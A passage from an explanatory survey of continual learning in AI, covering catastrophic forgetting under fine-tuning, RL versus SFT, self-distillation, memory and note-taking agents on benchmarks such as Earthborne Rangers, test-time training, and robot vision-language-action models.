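Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on Natural Questions, a set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well. Part of the advantage came from using plain gradient descent, but sparse memory also forgot less when all the methods used Adam. Sparse memory updated 500 slots per step, so a thousand facts could change at most half of the memory. A much longer sequence would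 have to reuse slots, which the experiment did not test. The researchers also had to pre-train the model with the memory layers in place. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to existing models and also reports little forgetting.

### Choosing the right part without a label

Training a separate adapter for each task prevents forgetting only if the system selects the right adapter. If it does so 80% of the time, and each adapter is 95% accurate on its own task and always wrong on others, overall accuracy is 76%. A learned selector can also forget, and choosing the most confident adapter may be unreliable because adapters trained on different data may not have comparable confidence scores. Sparse memory avoids an explicit choice because each token's lookup determines which memory slots are used.

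Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, combine sharing with selection. They freeze the whole model and learn small edits to its hidden states, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. An edit changes a hidden state in only a few directions. Similar tasks share a set of edits, and each task also has a small private set in the deepest layers. For a new task, the program does the following:

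1. It trains a trial set of edits briefly and compares the resulting outputs with those of each existing shared set, using stored prompts from old tasks. The new task joins the closest set, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
2. It trains the edits on the new task with a KL penalty that keeps their outputs close to those of the shared set. This is the penalty from learning without forgetting.
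3. It merges the result into the shared set with weight 0.6/(0.6 + k), where k is the remaining KL divergence. A task with k = 0.6 gets a weight of one half, and one with k = 2.4 gets a fifth.

On a sequence of eight varied tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, CRAFT averaged 39.5% and lost 2.4 points to forgetting. The best competing method, which groups LoRA adapters, averaged 36.1% and lost 7.4 points. With the larger Llama-2-7B-Chat, CRAFT's lead in average score was only 0.2 points. For 15 tasks, CRAFT stored 6.4 million numbers, half as many as storing one LoRA adapter per task would require.

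At test time, a classifier predicts the task from the edited hidden states. It was right for all eight tasks, so CRAFT scored as well as it did with task labels. Choosing the shared set that best predicted the prompts was right for only three. But CRAFT's classifier averages its predictions over several prompts known to come from the same task. A public chatbot receives single questions on mixed subjects, so this result does not show that the selection problem is solved there. CRAFT also depends on stored prompts, although it does not retrain its edits on them.

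### The families compared

Feng and colleagues ran methods from all three families on the same model with the same number of training passes. The table shows average final scores on their 15-task sequence and on a second sequence of 15 text-generation tasks. O-LoRA gives each task its own adapter and keeps it orthogonal to the earlier ones.

| Method | What it keeps | Classification, mostly | Generation |
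|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 36.0% | 8.2% |
| EWC | Old value and stiffness of each trained weight | 44.8% | 32.9% |
| O-LoRA | One adapter per task | 54.1% | 23.7% |
| Simple mixed replay | 2% of old data | 65.1% | 34.6% |
| FOREVER | 2% of old data and a copy of the old trained weights | 69.4% | 42.1% |
| Joint training | All data | 77.8% | 48.2% |

Replay did best on both sequences, but simple replay led EWC by only 1.7 points on generation. EWC and O-LoRA each beat the other on one sequence, so neither is generally better.

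The methods also use resources at different times. EWC's memory stays fixed as tasks accumulate, because its quadratic penalties can be summed into one, and it needs the old data only once, at the end of each task, to compute the stiffness. Replay adds computation to every later training run, and either its store of old data grows or each old task gets a smaller share of it. Adapters take few resources to train and need no old data, but their number grows with the number of tasks, and a system without task labels has to choose among them for every answer.

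Developers can also combine these approaches. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on new biographies with 10% self-generated replay, and it then got the first token right for 22% of the old facts. When they also froze its six lowest layers, the figure rose to 45%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

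## How the new training data affects what is forgotten

Replay, penalties and frozen layers protect what a model already knows, but developers can also reduce forgetting by changing how they teach the new material. Two models can learn the same task equally well but lose very different amounts of their earlier abilities, depending on who wrote the answers they trained on and how varied those answers were.

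### Who writes the training text

Suppose a developer wants a language model to answer chemistry questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects good answers in advance and trains the model to give each of their tokens a higher probability. In distillation, the developer trains the model to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to those of a teacher model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each question and weights each answer by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

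Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just written itself ("policy" is the RL term for the way a model chooses its outputs). Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, treats the source of the text and the source of the signal as separate choices:

| Method | Who writes the text | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model, in advance | The next token of that text |
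| Offline distillation | The teacher | The teacher's probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | The teacher's probabilities |
| RL | The model in training | A score |

The source of the training text matters because each token depends on the ones before it. A model trained only on an expert's answers gets no training in continuing from its own mistakes.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

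The KL divergence, which some replay methods use as a penalty, can also measure how far training has moved a model. Suppose a network has to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The first row shows its starting probabilities for a blurry 4, and the other rows show two ways it could improve.

| | "4" | "8" | "9" (wrong) | KL from the start |
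|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Network A | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.18 |
| Network B | 4% | 92% | 4% | 1.64 |

For network A, with the starting network as the first distribution, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.72) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.24) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.04) = 0.18. Both networks are right 96% of the time, but B has moved much further from the starting network.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the new network first, it is 0.11 for A and 1.23 for B. SFT minimises a KL divergence with the target first, while RL with a penalty on drift minimises one with the model first. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the key difference is that the examples come from the target in SFT and from the model in RL.

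### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training tends to find solutions like network A, and that such solutions forget less. If the starting network gives 100 answers, about 60 will be "4", 20 "8" and 20 "9". Keeping only the right ones leaves "4" and "8" in their old ratio, at 75% and 25%. *RL's Razor* proves that this distribution is the closest to the starting one among those that are always right. Its divergence, with the new distribution first, is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. If someone instead labels every even digit "8", the labels include answers that the starting network was unlikely to give, and SFT on them leads towards network B.

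They also prove that a basic RL method converges to the closest solution the model can represent. The proof assumes that the set of possible models is convex, meaning that mixing any two of them gives another model in the set. Real networks may not satisfy this assumption, so most of the support comes from experiments.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Because a model can always forget less by learning less, they trained dozens of versions with different settings. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

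To find out what predicts forgetting, the team trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on telling even digits from odd. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method the team used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

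The digit task also made it possible to calculate the set of correct labels closest to the starting network. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns to give, and RL is one way of finding suitable answers.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) had also found that RL forgets less when a model is trained on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, but attributed this to how RL weights good and bad answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation by comparing four methods on science questions. On-policy training that ignored wrong answers performed much like GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers performed much like SFT. This suggests that RL forgets less because it trains on on-policy text.

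### Does distance from the start explain forgetting?

Chen, Razin and colleagues found a similar gap in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks. Removing GRPO's penalty on drift usually made little difference.

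One of their results complicates the argument from *RL's Razor*. In the digit example, keeping the starting network's correct answers gives the solution closest to that network, so SFT on such answers should cause little forgetting. But models trained for two rounds on their own correct answers, collected before training, forgot severely. They also moved far from their starting point, with a KL divergence of 39.3 for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Perhaps repeated training on a few fixed answers taught the models to copy those answers instead of the distribution they came from. When the models generated new answers at the start of each round, they forgot little or nothing, and this requires less computation than generating new text at every step.

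The link between KL and forgetting was also weaker in this study, with a correlation of 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. This may be partly because the scale of KL varies so much between tasks. Training the same Llama model on its own answers to arithmetic puzzles led to a KL 20 times higher than training it on its own answers to MMLU questions, but caused less forgetting.

Two small studies from 2026 also give reason to doubt that distance alone explains forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained with RL kept more of its old abilities than one trained with SFT, despite a larger KL from the base model. However, they measured KL on tests of old abilities, while the proposed law uses KL on the new task, and their RL training started from the SFT model. Nie, who measured drift using the words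 in the outputs rather than KL, found two models that had drifted by almost the same amount, although one kept 83% of its earlier scores and the other 95%. Nie also found that SFT is not always destructive, since mild SFT improved mathematics with almost no forgetting.

Forgetting may also depend on how far the new task is from what the model already does. Chen and colleagues simulated a model's outputs as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one free to move to the new task. RL moved the free curve and left the old one almost unchanged, while SFT took probability away from the old one. But when they moved the new target further away, RL also began to cause forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar model that SFT on new data alone ends with no weight on the old curve, even though the model could represent both.

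### RL can forget what it has just learned

In RL, the training data changes even when the list of questions stays fixed. In GRPO, a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong has no effect, because every answer's reward equals the group average. The questions that affect training therefore change as the model improves.

In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of data order by saving the successful answers from RL runs and using them for SFT on fresh copies of the model. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers in random order. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming, performance on each problem ended an average of 12.4 points below its previous best with the original order and 4.3 points below with the random order. Final accuracy was 53.2% with the original order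 and 57.0% with the random order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject, and lower final accuracy in four. Replaying earlier successes during RL reduced forgetting, so on-policy training doesn't remove the need for replay.

### Self-distillation, step by step

RL needs a way to score answers and a model that sometimes succeeds. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose an on-policy method that needs only example answers. It uses one model as both student and teacher:

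1. The student sees a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the same question together with an expert's answer, and an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a running average.

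On a test of tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the right action 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time as teacher, when it was given the expert's answer. Seeing the answer didn't change the model's usual behaviour very much. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

When one model learned science, tool use and medicine in turn, self-distillation preserved each skill as the next one arrived, while with SFT the model lost earlier skills. Training on text written by the same teacher worked less well than training on the student's own text. Self-distillation also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025. The model got every detail right in 89% of answers, compared with 80% after SFT on questions and answers. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after SFT.

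Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT for a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better for one with 7 billion and seven points better for one with 14 billion.

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results for a related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees solutions or feedback. The study trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, but by the end of the sequence that score had fallen to 34.4% and the tool use score to 9.9%. A version with a faster-changing teacher collapsed completely. GRPO reached only 44.7% in mathematics at first, but finished above the original model in every category.

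Wang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's detailed signal. GRPO rewards all right answers equally, whereas the SDPO teacher assigns probabilities to every token, favouring particular wording and formatting even when they don't affect whether the answer is right. Training the student to match those probabilities changes the model more than the task requires. On-policy training therefore doesn't guarantee a solution close to the original model, because the student's text determines only the contexts it is trained on, while the teacher's probabilities determine the direction of the updates.

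### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on a long series of small updates. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before teaching the next.

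Some models were trained only on the same statement in two formats, while others were trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. The tests used new questions, some of which required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted answers that only stated the fact.

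After training on a single fact, models that saw the same statement repeated scored 26–28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, so they could often recite the fact without being able to use it. The gap was 3–4 points for models trained on varied examples. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently help.

The researchers also tried distillation, using the prompts from the varied examples and a teacher that had the fact in its own prompt. After all twenty facts, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was:

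| Training | Accuracy on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| SFT on repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, teacher first in the KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, student first in the KL | 31% |
| SFT on varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of facts, SFT scored 2.9% with repeated statements and 36.8% with varied examples.

Varied examples could help by storing each fact more firmly or by making later training less harmful. To find out which, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, changing the data for the first fact and the later ones separately. Accuracy on the first fact was:

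| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later examples raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, while varying the first fact's examples had no clear effect. A developer therefore can't protect a fact just by teaching it well, because whether the model retains it depends mostly on the training data that follows.

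Training on one sentence over and over seems to harm recall of earlier facts by teaching the model to produce that sentence even when the question is about something else. After twenty updates with repeated statements, 68.8% of the wrong answers about facts on which a model failed every question contained material from a fact it had learned later.

Separating the adapters did not clearly help. O-LoRA, which penalises each new adapter for using the same directions as earlier ones, reduced their overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using the facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The adapters barely overlapped to begin with, so there was little for the method to improve.

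The model failed every question about some facts, yet the sentences stating those facts kept a median of 69% of their log-probability gain, as mentioned earlier. This resembles spurious forgetting, but a sentence's higher probability doesn't prove that the model could recover the fact.

Even with varied examples, the model's score on 100 general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty updates. It could still use information in its prompt fairly well. When the prompt included the relevant fact, it correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required using the facts.

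### What this means for on-policy training

The results support part of the on-policy claim. With the same prompts, distillation on the student's own text preserved at least twice as much as distillation on the teacher's. But SFT on fixed, varied text did better than either, so on-policy text is neither necessary for retention nor always the best choice.

The comparison with SFT was uneven, however, because SFT used complete answers written by Claude Sonnet 5, while distillation used only the prompts and relied on a 4-billion-weight teacher that earlier updates had damaged. Final accuracy also depends on how well each method taught the facts initially. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that smaller weight changes may explain some of the benefit of variety.

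On-policy training may also suit facts less well than skills. If a model already gives the right answer 42% of the time, as in the tool-use test, the closest model that is always right has a KL divergence from it of ln(1/0.42) = 0.87. If it is right only 4% of the time, as the original Qwen3 model was on the invented facts, the divergence is 3.2. Even the smallest change that would make it always right is then large, and it would rarely produce a right answer for RL to reward.

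That can't be the whole explanation, because self-distillation beat SFT on the 2025 disasters, which the model initially knew nothing about. That experiment taught many facts together and used a larger model. Since the advantage of self-distillation grew with model size up to 14 billion weights, the results for Qwen3-4B may underestimate how well self-distillation would work in a leading model.

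## Learning after release without retraining the weights

Self-distillation, replay and adapters all store new learning in a model's weights. Many deployed systems instead leave the weights alone and keep what they learn as text. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, covers both approaches with one formula. If θ is the weights, s is everything the system keeps outside them, and e is its latest experience, a learning step is

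(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

where U is the update procedure. Fine-tuning changes θ. With frozen weights only s changes, so anything the system has learned has to reach the model through its prompt.

### Context, notes and retrieval

In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the weights. For example, a model given three invoices labelled with a company's private codes can often label a fourth correctly. It does this through attention, which compares each new token with the earlier ones and draws information from those that match. Nothing is lost while the text stays in the prompt, but every model has a maximum context length. Longer prompts also require more computation, since each new token needs ten times as many comparisons with 100,000 tokens of history as with 10,000.

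The software around the model, often called a harness, handles longer histories in three main ways. It can let the model write notes and read them in later sessions. It can store many records, search them for each new task, and put the best matches into the prompt (retrieval). It can also replace a long conversation with a summary when the context is nearly full (compaction).

Notes, retrieval and compaction can each lose information. For example, an agent that discovers a supplier's prices exclude tax may not judge this worth writing down in its notes. Retrieval may miss the record when the agent is later asked what an order will cost, and compaction may leave the point about tax out of the summary.

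### Weights that change while the model reads

Some systems combine both approaches. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes slow weights, which stay fixed after training, from fast weights, which change with the current input. Test-time training updates the fast weights using the text the model is processing.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limited a model's attention to the last 8,000 tokens or so, which left the weights to carry anything older. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, the program updates the fast weights W:

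new W = W − learning rate × average gradient of the next-token loss over the batch

A model can learn from a user's document by ordinary gradient descent, with the document as training data. If the first page of a contract says that "the Vessel" is a ship named Aurora, the update makes the model more likely to predict "Aurora" in later passages about the Vessel, even after the first page is outside the attention window.

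In a small experiment without attention, these updates barely helped a model pre-trained in the usual way, because ordinary pre-training optimises the weights for use without further updates. The researchers therefore treated each training text as a user's document, ran the updates on it, and adjusted the starting weights to lower the resulting loss. After this, the small model did almost as well as one with full attention.

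To protect older knowledge, the full method updates only some layers in the last quarter of the network and adds a fixed layer beside each of them. With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster.

However, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nested Learning* that what a model learns through test-time training disappears with the context. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) also warns against treating a lower loss on the current text as evidence that a deployed model will remember a user's corrections. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes methods that periodically move information from the context into long-term weights in a "sleep" phase, but changing those weights brings back the risk of forgetting.

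Nested Learning, developed at Google, uses several speeds of learning. In a standard language model, attention responds to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, don't change after training. Behrouz and colleagues replace each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C follows this rule:

every C tokens: new weights = old weights − sum of (learning rate × gradient) over the last C tokens

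Each block's weights stay the same between updates. If three blocks update every 512, 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, a text of 32,768 tokens would update them 64 times, 8 times and once, respectively. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while the slow ones keep it for longer. The system can also learn the fast blocks' starting weights at a level that updates less often, so a fast block may recover knowledge it has lost.

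Hope, the researchers' test model, combines these blocks with a memory that learns how to update itself. With 1.3 billion weights, it averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard design. In another experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in their context. Ordinary in-context learning lost most of its benefit, but a version of Hope with three extra memory levels almost matched the results of in-context learning on each language separately.

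Hope was much worse than the standard design at exact recall. When models had to find one of several labelled facts in a 16,000-token text, Hope scored 14.8% and the standard design 61.4%. A version of Hope with full attention scored 60.8%, so compressing a text into weights does not yet replace looking back at it. The models also learned only two languages in sequence, so the results don't show whether such a model could keep learning for months.

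### How much does experience help?

A capable model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its experience from earlier tasks and once with a reset before every task. They define

gain = reward with experience − reward without it

normalised gain = gain / (maximum reward − reward without experience)

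The benchmark, released in June 2026, covers six domains: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each has hidden regularities that a system can discover only through experience. In the radio task, for example, transmitters go silent for long periods, so a system without memory misses them. The task has 90 scans, each worth at most 1 point. Keeping GPT-5.4's full history in context raised its total from 19.8 to 46.2, which is 38% of the 70.2 points it could have gained.

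The table shows results averaged over all six domains. Mem0 automatically extracts and retrieves memories, ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and Claude Code is an agent harness that uses compaction.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
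| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. With the same model, plain context beat notes and ACE. Its lead over Mem0 is less clear, since the two had almost the same gain, although plain context earned more reward overall. The benchmark also favours plain context because each sequence has only 12 to 120 tasks, whereas memory systems are mainly meant for histories too long to fit in the context.

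The models on the leaderboard are also out of date. In late 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original 12 systems, and the newest Claude model among them was Opus 4.7, from April.

### When memory makes agents worse

Experience can lower performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a total reward of 317 at poker when its memory was reset before each hand, but only 115 when it kept notes. Asawa and colleagues also report that systems often kept wrong early beliefs after feedback showed their answers were wrong. This matters in the database task, where a change halfway through renames tables and alters columns, so some earlier lessons no longer apply.

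Some systems made the opposite mistake and overreacted to recent results. In the sales task, one agent decided it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. After the next round of feedback, it forecast growth from 321 to 580. In the disease task, an agent dismissed relevant evidence it had seen in earlier studies and gave the same survival estimates for 28 of 36 patient groups.

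Whether memory helps depends partly on how the tasks are related. Also in June 2026, *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) compared task sequences designed to let later tasks reuse earlier solutions with sequences that had no such guarantee. The designed sequences made it easier to tell which memory systems could pick up new lessons. On the other sequences, and on tasks held out from the sequence, gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents perform worse. An average over loosely related tasks may therefore be a poor measure of a memory system.

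A lesson from one kind of task can also mislead an agent on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) stored code-repair instructions separately for each type of task and retrieved them only for tasks of that type. Over 27 sequences, this raised average performance by 0.055 compared with an agent that never updated its memory, and by 0.063 compared with one that used a single memory for all tasks, which means that sharing one memory did slightly worse than never updating it.

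Newer models still get uneven benefits from experience. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. A quarter of the way into the time limit, agents with experience led those without it by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

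Much of the early lead may come from submitting a valid solution sooner, which is useful but doesn't show that the agent has become a better researcher. An agent scores zero until it submits a valid solution, and experience helped Kimi K3 produce its first solution 9.2 minutes earlier. If that solution scored 70 points, the time saved would add about 21 points to its average over the half hour, roughly equal to its whole measured advantage.

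*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of levels and completed 23.3% of tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 46% of levels and complete about 24% of tasks, so the result is compatible with an agent that gets neither better nor worse as it progresses. The score also can't show how much the agent learned, because it doesn't subtract what the agent could do without experience.

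### Earthborne Rangers

The clearest change during 2026 came in a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI runs using the board game Earthborne Rangers. A player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, 21 of which count in the benchmark. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, relies mostly on cards and takes a long time to master. The models play the opening section repeatedly and can take notes, and only their last few attempts count towards the score.

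Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 plays. One reason was poor tactics. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and a day in the game ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and a random player 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, so they had about half as many rounds per day as an expert. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the choice of deck could double the achievable score. A written guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

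Epoch then recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, with up to ten plays each. Two dropped out, and the best player achieved all 21 objectives. In September, GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply because the model had learned to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the card too. Epoch considered this a legitimate strategy but banned the card because the benchmark was meant to measure broader learning. In tests, the ban did not significantly affect the scores of several other leading models.

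According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models now do better on average than the median human player and occasionally match the best. To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch subtracts a model's best score in a separate run of two plays from its best score in the last two of ten plays. In July this difference was about zero or negative. By October it was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and between 2 and 3 for other leading models. The weights were frozen, so the improvement had to come through notes and summaries.

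Epoch stopped running 18-play tests because the extra plays had little effect, which suggests that the learning levels off early. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because human learning was measured as the change from each person's first two plays to their last two, and people knew the first plays would not count.

In an outside audit in July, Generality Labs praised the game but concluded that the setup "may measure continual learning" while making it harder for models to show what they can do. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes and warning them before compaction. Epoch AI declined, because it considers organising notes and coping with compaction part of the ability being tested. It accepts, however, that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models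 can learn.

The auditors' concern is reasonable, since software settings can affect scores about as much as the learning does. Compacting the context earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or 2.8 objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points, or 2.5 objectives.

### Do the weights have to change?

Behrouz and Mirrokni (*Introducing Nested Learning*, 2025) compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Richard Sutton also objects that the models' weights never change in use. Cheng and colleagues, however, hold that agents can learn continually by storing and reusing instructions, and Bob McGrew thinks the breakthroughs needed for human-level AI have already been made. The case for changing weights has three main premises.

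New information keeps arriving after a model is released. Retrieval can supply much of it, and developers can train new models. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and by October Epoch had tested versions 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Periodic retraining can be expensive, and it doesn't teach a public model one company's private conventions. Notes can supply those conventions, and because they are text, the company can give them to the next model. Changes to the old model's weights would not carry over so easily.

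The second premise is that context is finite. The largest contexts in Epoch's tests were about a million tokens. At 20,000 words per working day, a person's reading and conversation would fill that in less than two months. A system doesn't need all of this at once if it can retrieve the right part, but recognising what is relevant is difficult. For example, a system asked to order a cake may not retrieve a note about a colleague's nut allergy. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* includes tests of whether a system brings up a fact that is only implicitly relevant.

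The third premise is that some skills cannot be written down. *UniMem* (2026) argues that retrieval absorbs new evidence quickly but often fails to turn recurring ways of doing a task into a stable skill. The July Earthborne Rangers results fit this view, because even a detailed guide didn't make the models good players. But a more specific guide later helped more, and newer models improved using only their own notes. A system can also store worked examples or programs when a skill is hard to describe.

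Putting knowledge into the weights doesn't guarantee that a model can use it either. O'Neill and colleagues' fine-tuned model used the invented facts much better when they were also in its prompt. Skills may behave differently from facts, and the third premise is the hardest to test, because when a model fails to use written advice, the cause could be the advice, the model or the skill itself.

Even if all three premises are true, releasing new models regularly might be enough. The practical disagreement is over how often the weights need to change and whether each user or company needs its own changes.

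### Abilities that appear after testing

If a model can learn after release, tests before release may miss some of its abilities. Epoch AI noted in July that this would make it harder to tell in advance whether a model has dangerous capabilities. In a harmless example from the later results, a test with only two plays would have missed the five objectives that Opus 5.5 gained from practice. To find such abilities, testers would have to let a model practise before they measure it, but they can't try every task that users might give it.

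Another problem with changing the weights, according to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), is that benchmark reports and safety reviews refer to one exact set of weights and no longer apply once an operator changes it. With notes, the weights stay as the testers approved them. The system may still behave differently, but operators can at least read and delete the notes, which is much harder to do with what a model has learned in its weights.

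## Robotics

Robots regularly face new domains, since no two kitchens have the same drawers, lighting and clutter. They also have far less suitable training data than language models. The web holds trillions of words but few records of the exact joint movements that load a dishwasher, so companies pay people to record demonstrations by steering robots through tasks by remote control. A demonstration on one robot may not suit another, because a movement that folds a shirt with short, light arms can fail with long, heavy ones. Mistakes can also cause damage. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the operators stopped one model after a single attempt at a drawer task, for safety reasons.

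### How small errors add up

A robot's movements determine what it sees next. If it grips a cup too low, the next camera image shows a tilted cup. The demonstrations may not include any tilted cups, because the human operators gripped the cup properly. The robot is then more likely to make another mistake. Language models trained only on an expert's answers have the same weakness, which is one argument for on-policy training.

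Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from its first error, so every later step also goes wrong. Its chance of an error-free run is about 37% over 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 13% over 200. On average, it takes 37 wrong steps in a run of 100 and 114 in a run of 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly triples the number of wrong steps. A robot that always recovered at once would average one wrong step in 100 and two in 200.

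Household tasks take many more steps than this. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that, on most of its robots, plans one second of movement and carries out 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of it before planning again. A five-minute task takes 600 to 1,000 such plans. If each plan had a 1% chance of error and the robot could not recover, it would finish fewer than one attempt in 400. To complete such tasks reliably, a robot must therefore make very few errors or recover from most of them, and it can learn to recover only if its training data include examples of recovery. The training data for π0.7 include failed attempts and recordings in which a person took over from the robot.

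### From images and words to movement

π0.7 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Developers build such a model by taking one pre-trained on images and text, usually from the web, and training it further on demonstrations. Its inputs are camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Its output is a short sequence of movements. Training maximises the average of

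log p(next movements | images, joint positions, instruction)

A robot trained to imitate demonstrations learns to predict the next movement, as a language model learns to predict the next word. But movements are continuous, and several different ones can be right. If half the demonstrators steer 10 cm to the left of a cup and half steer 10 cm to the right, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, and the robot will hit the cup.

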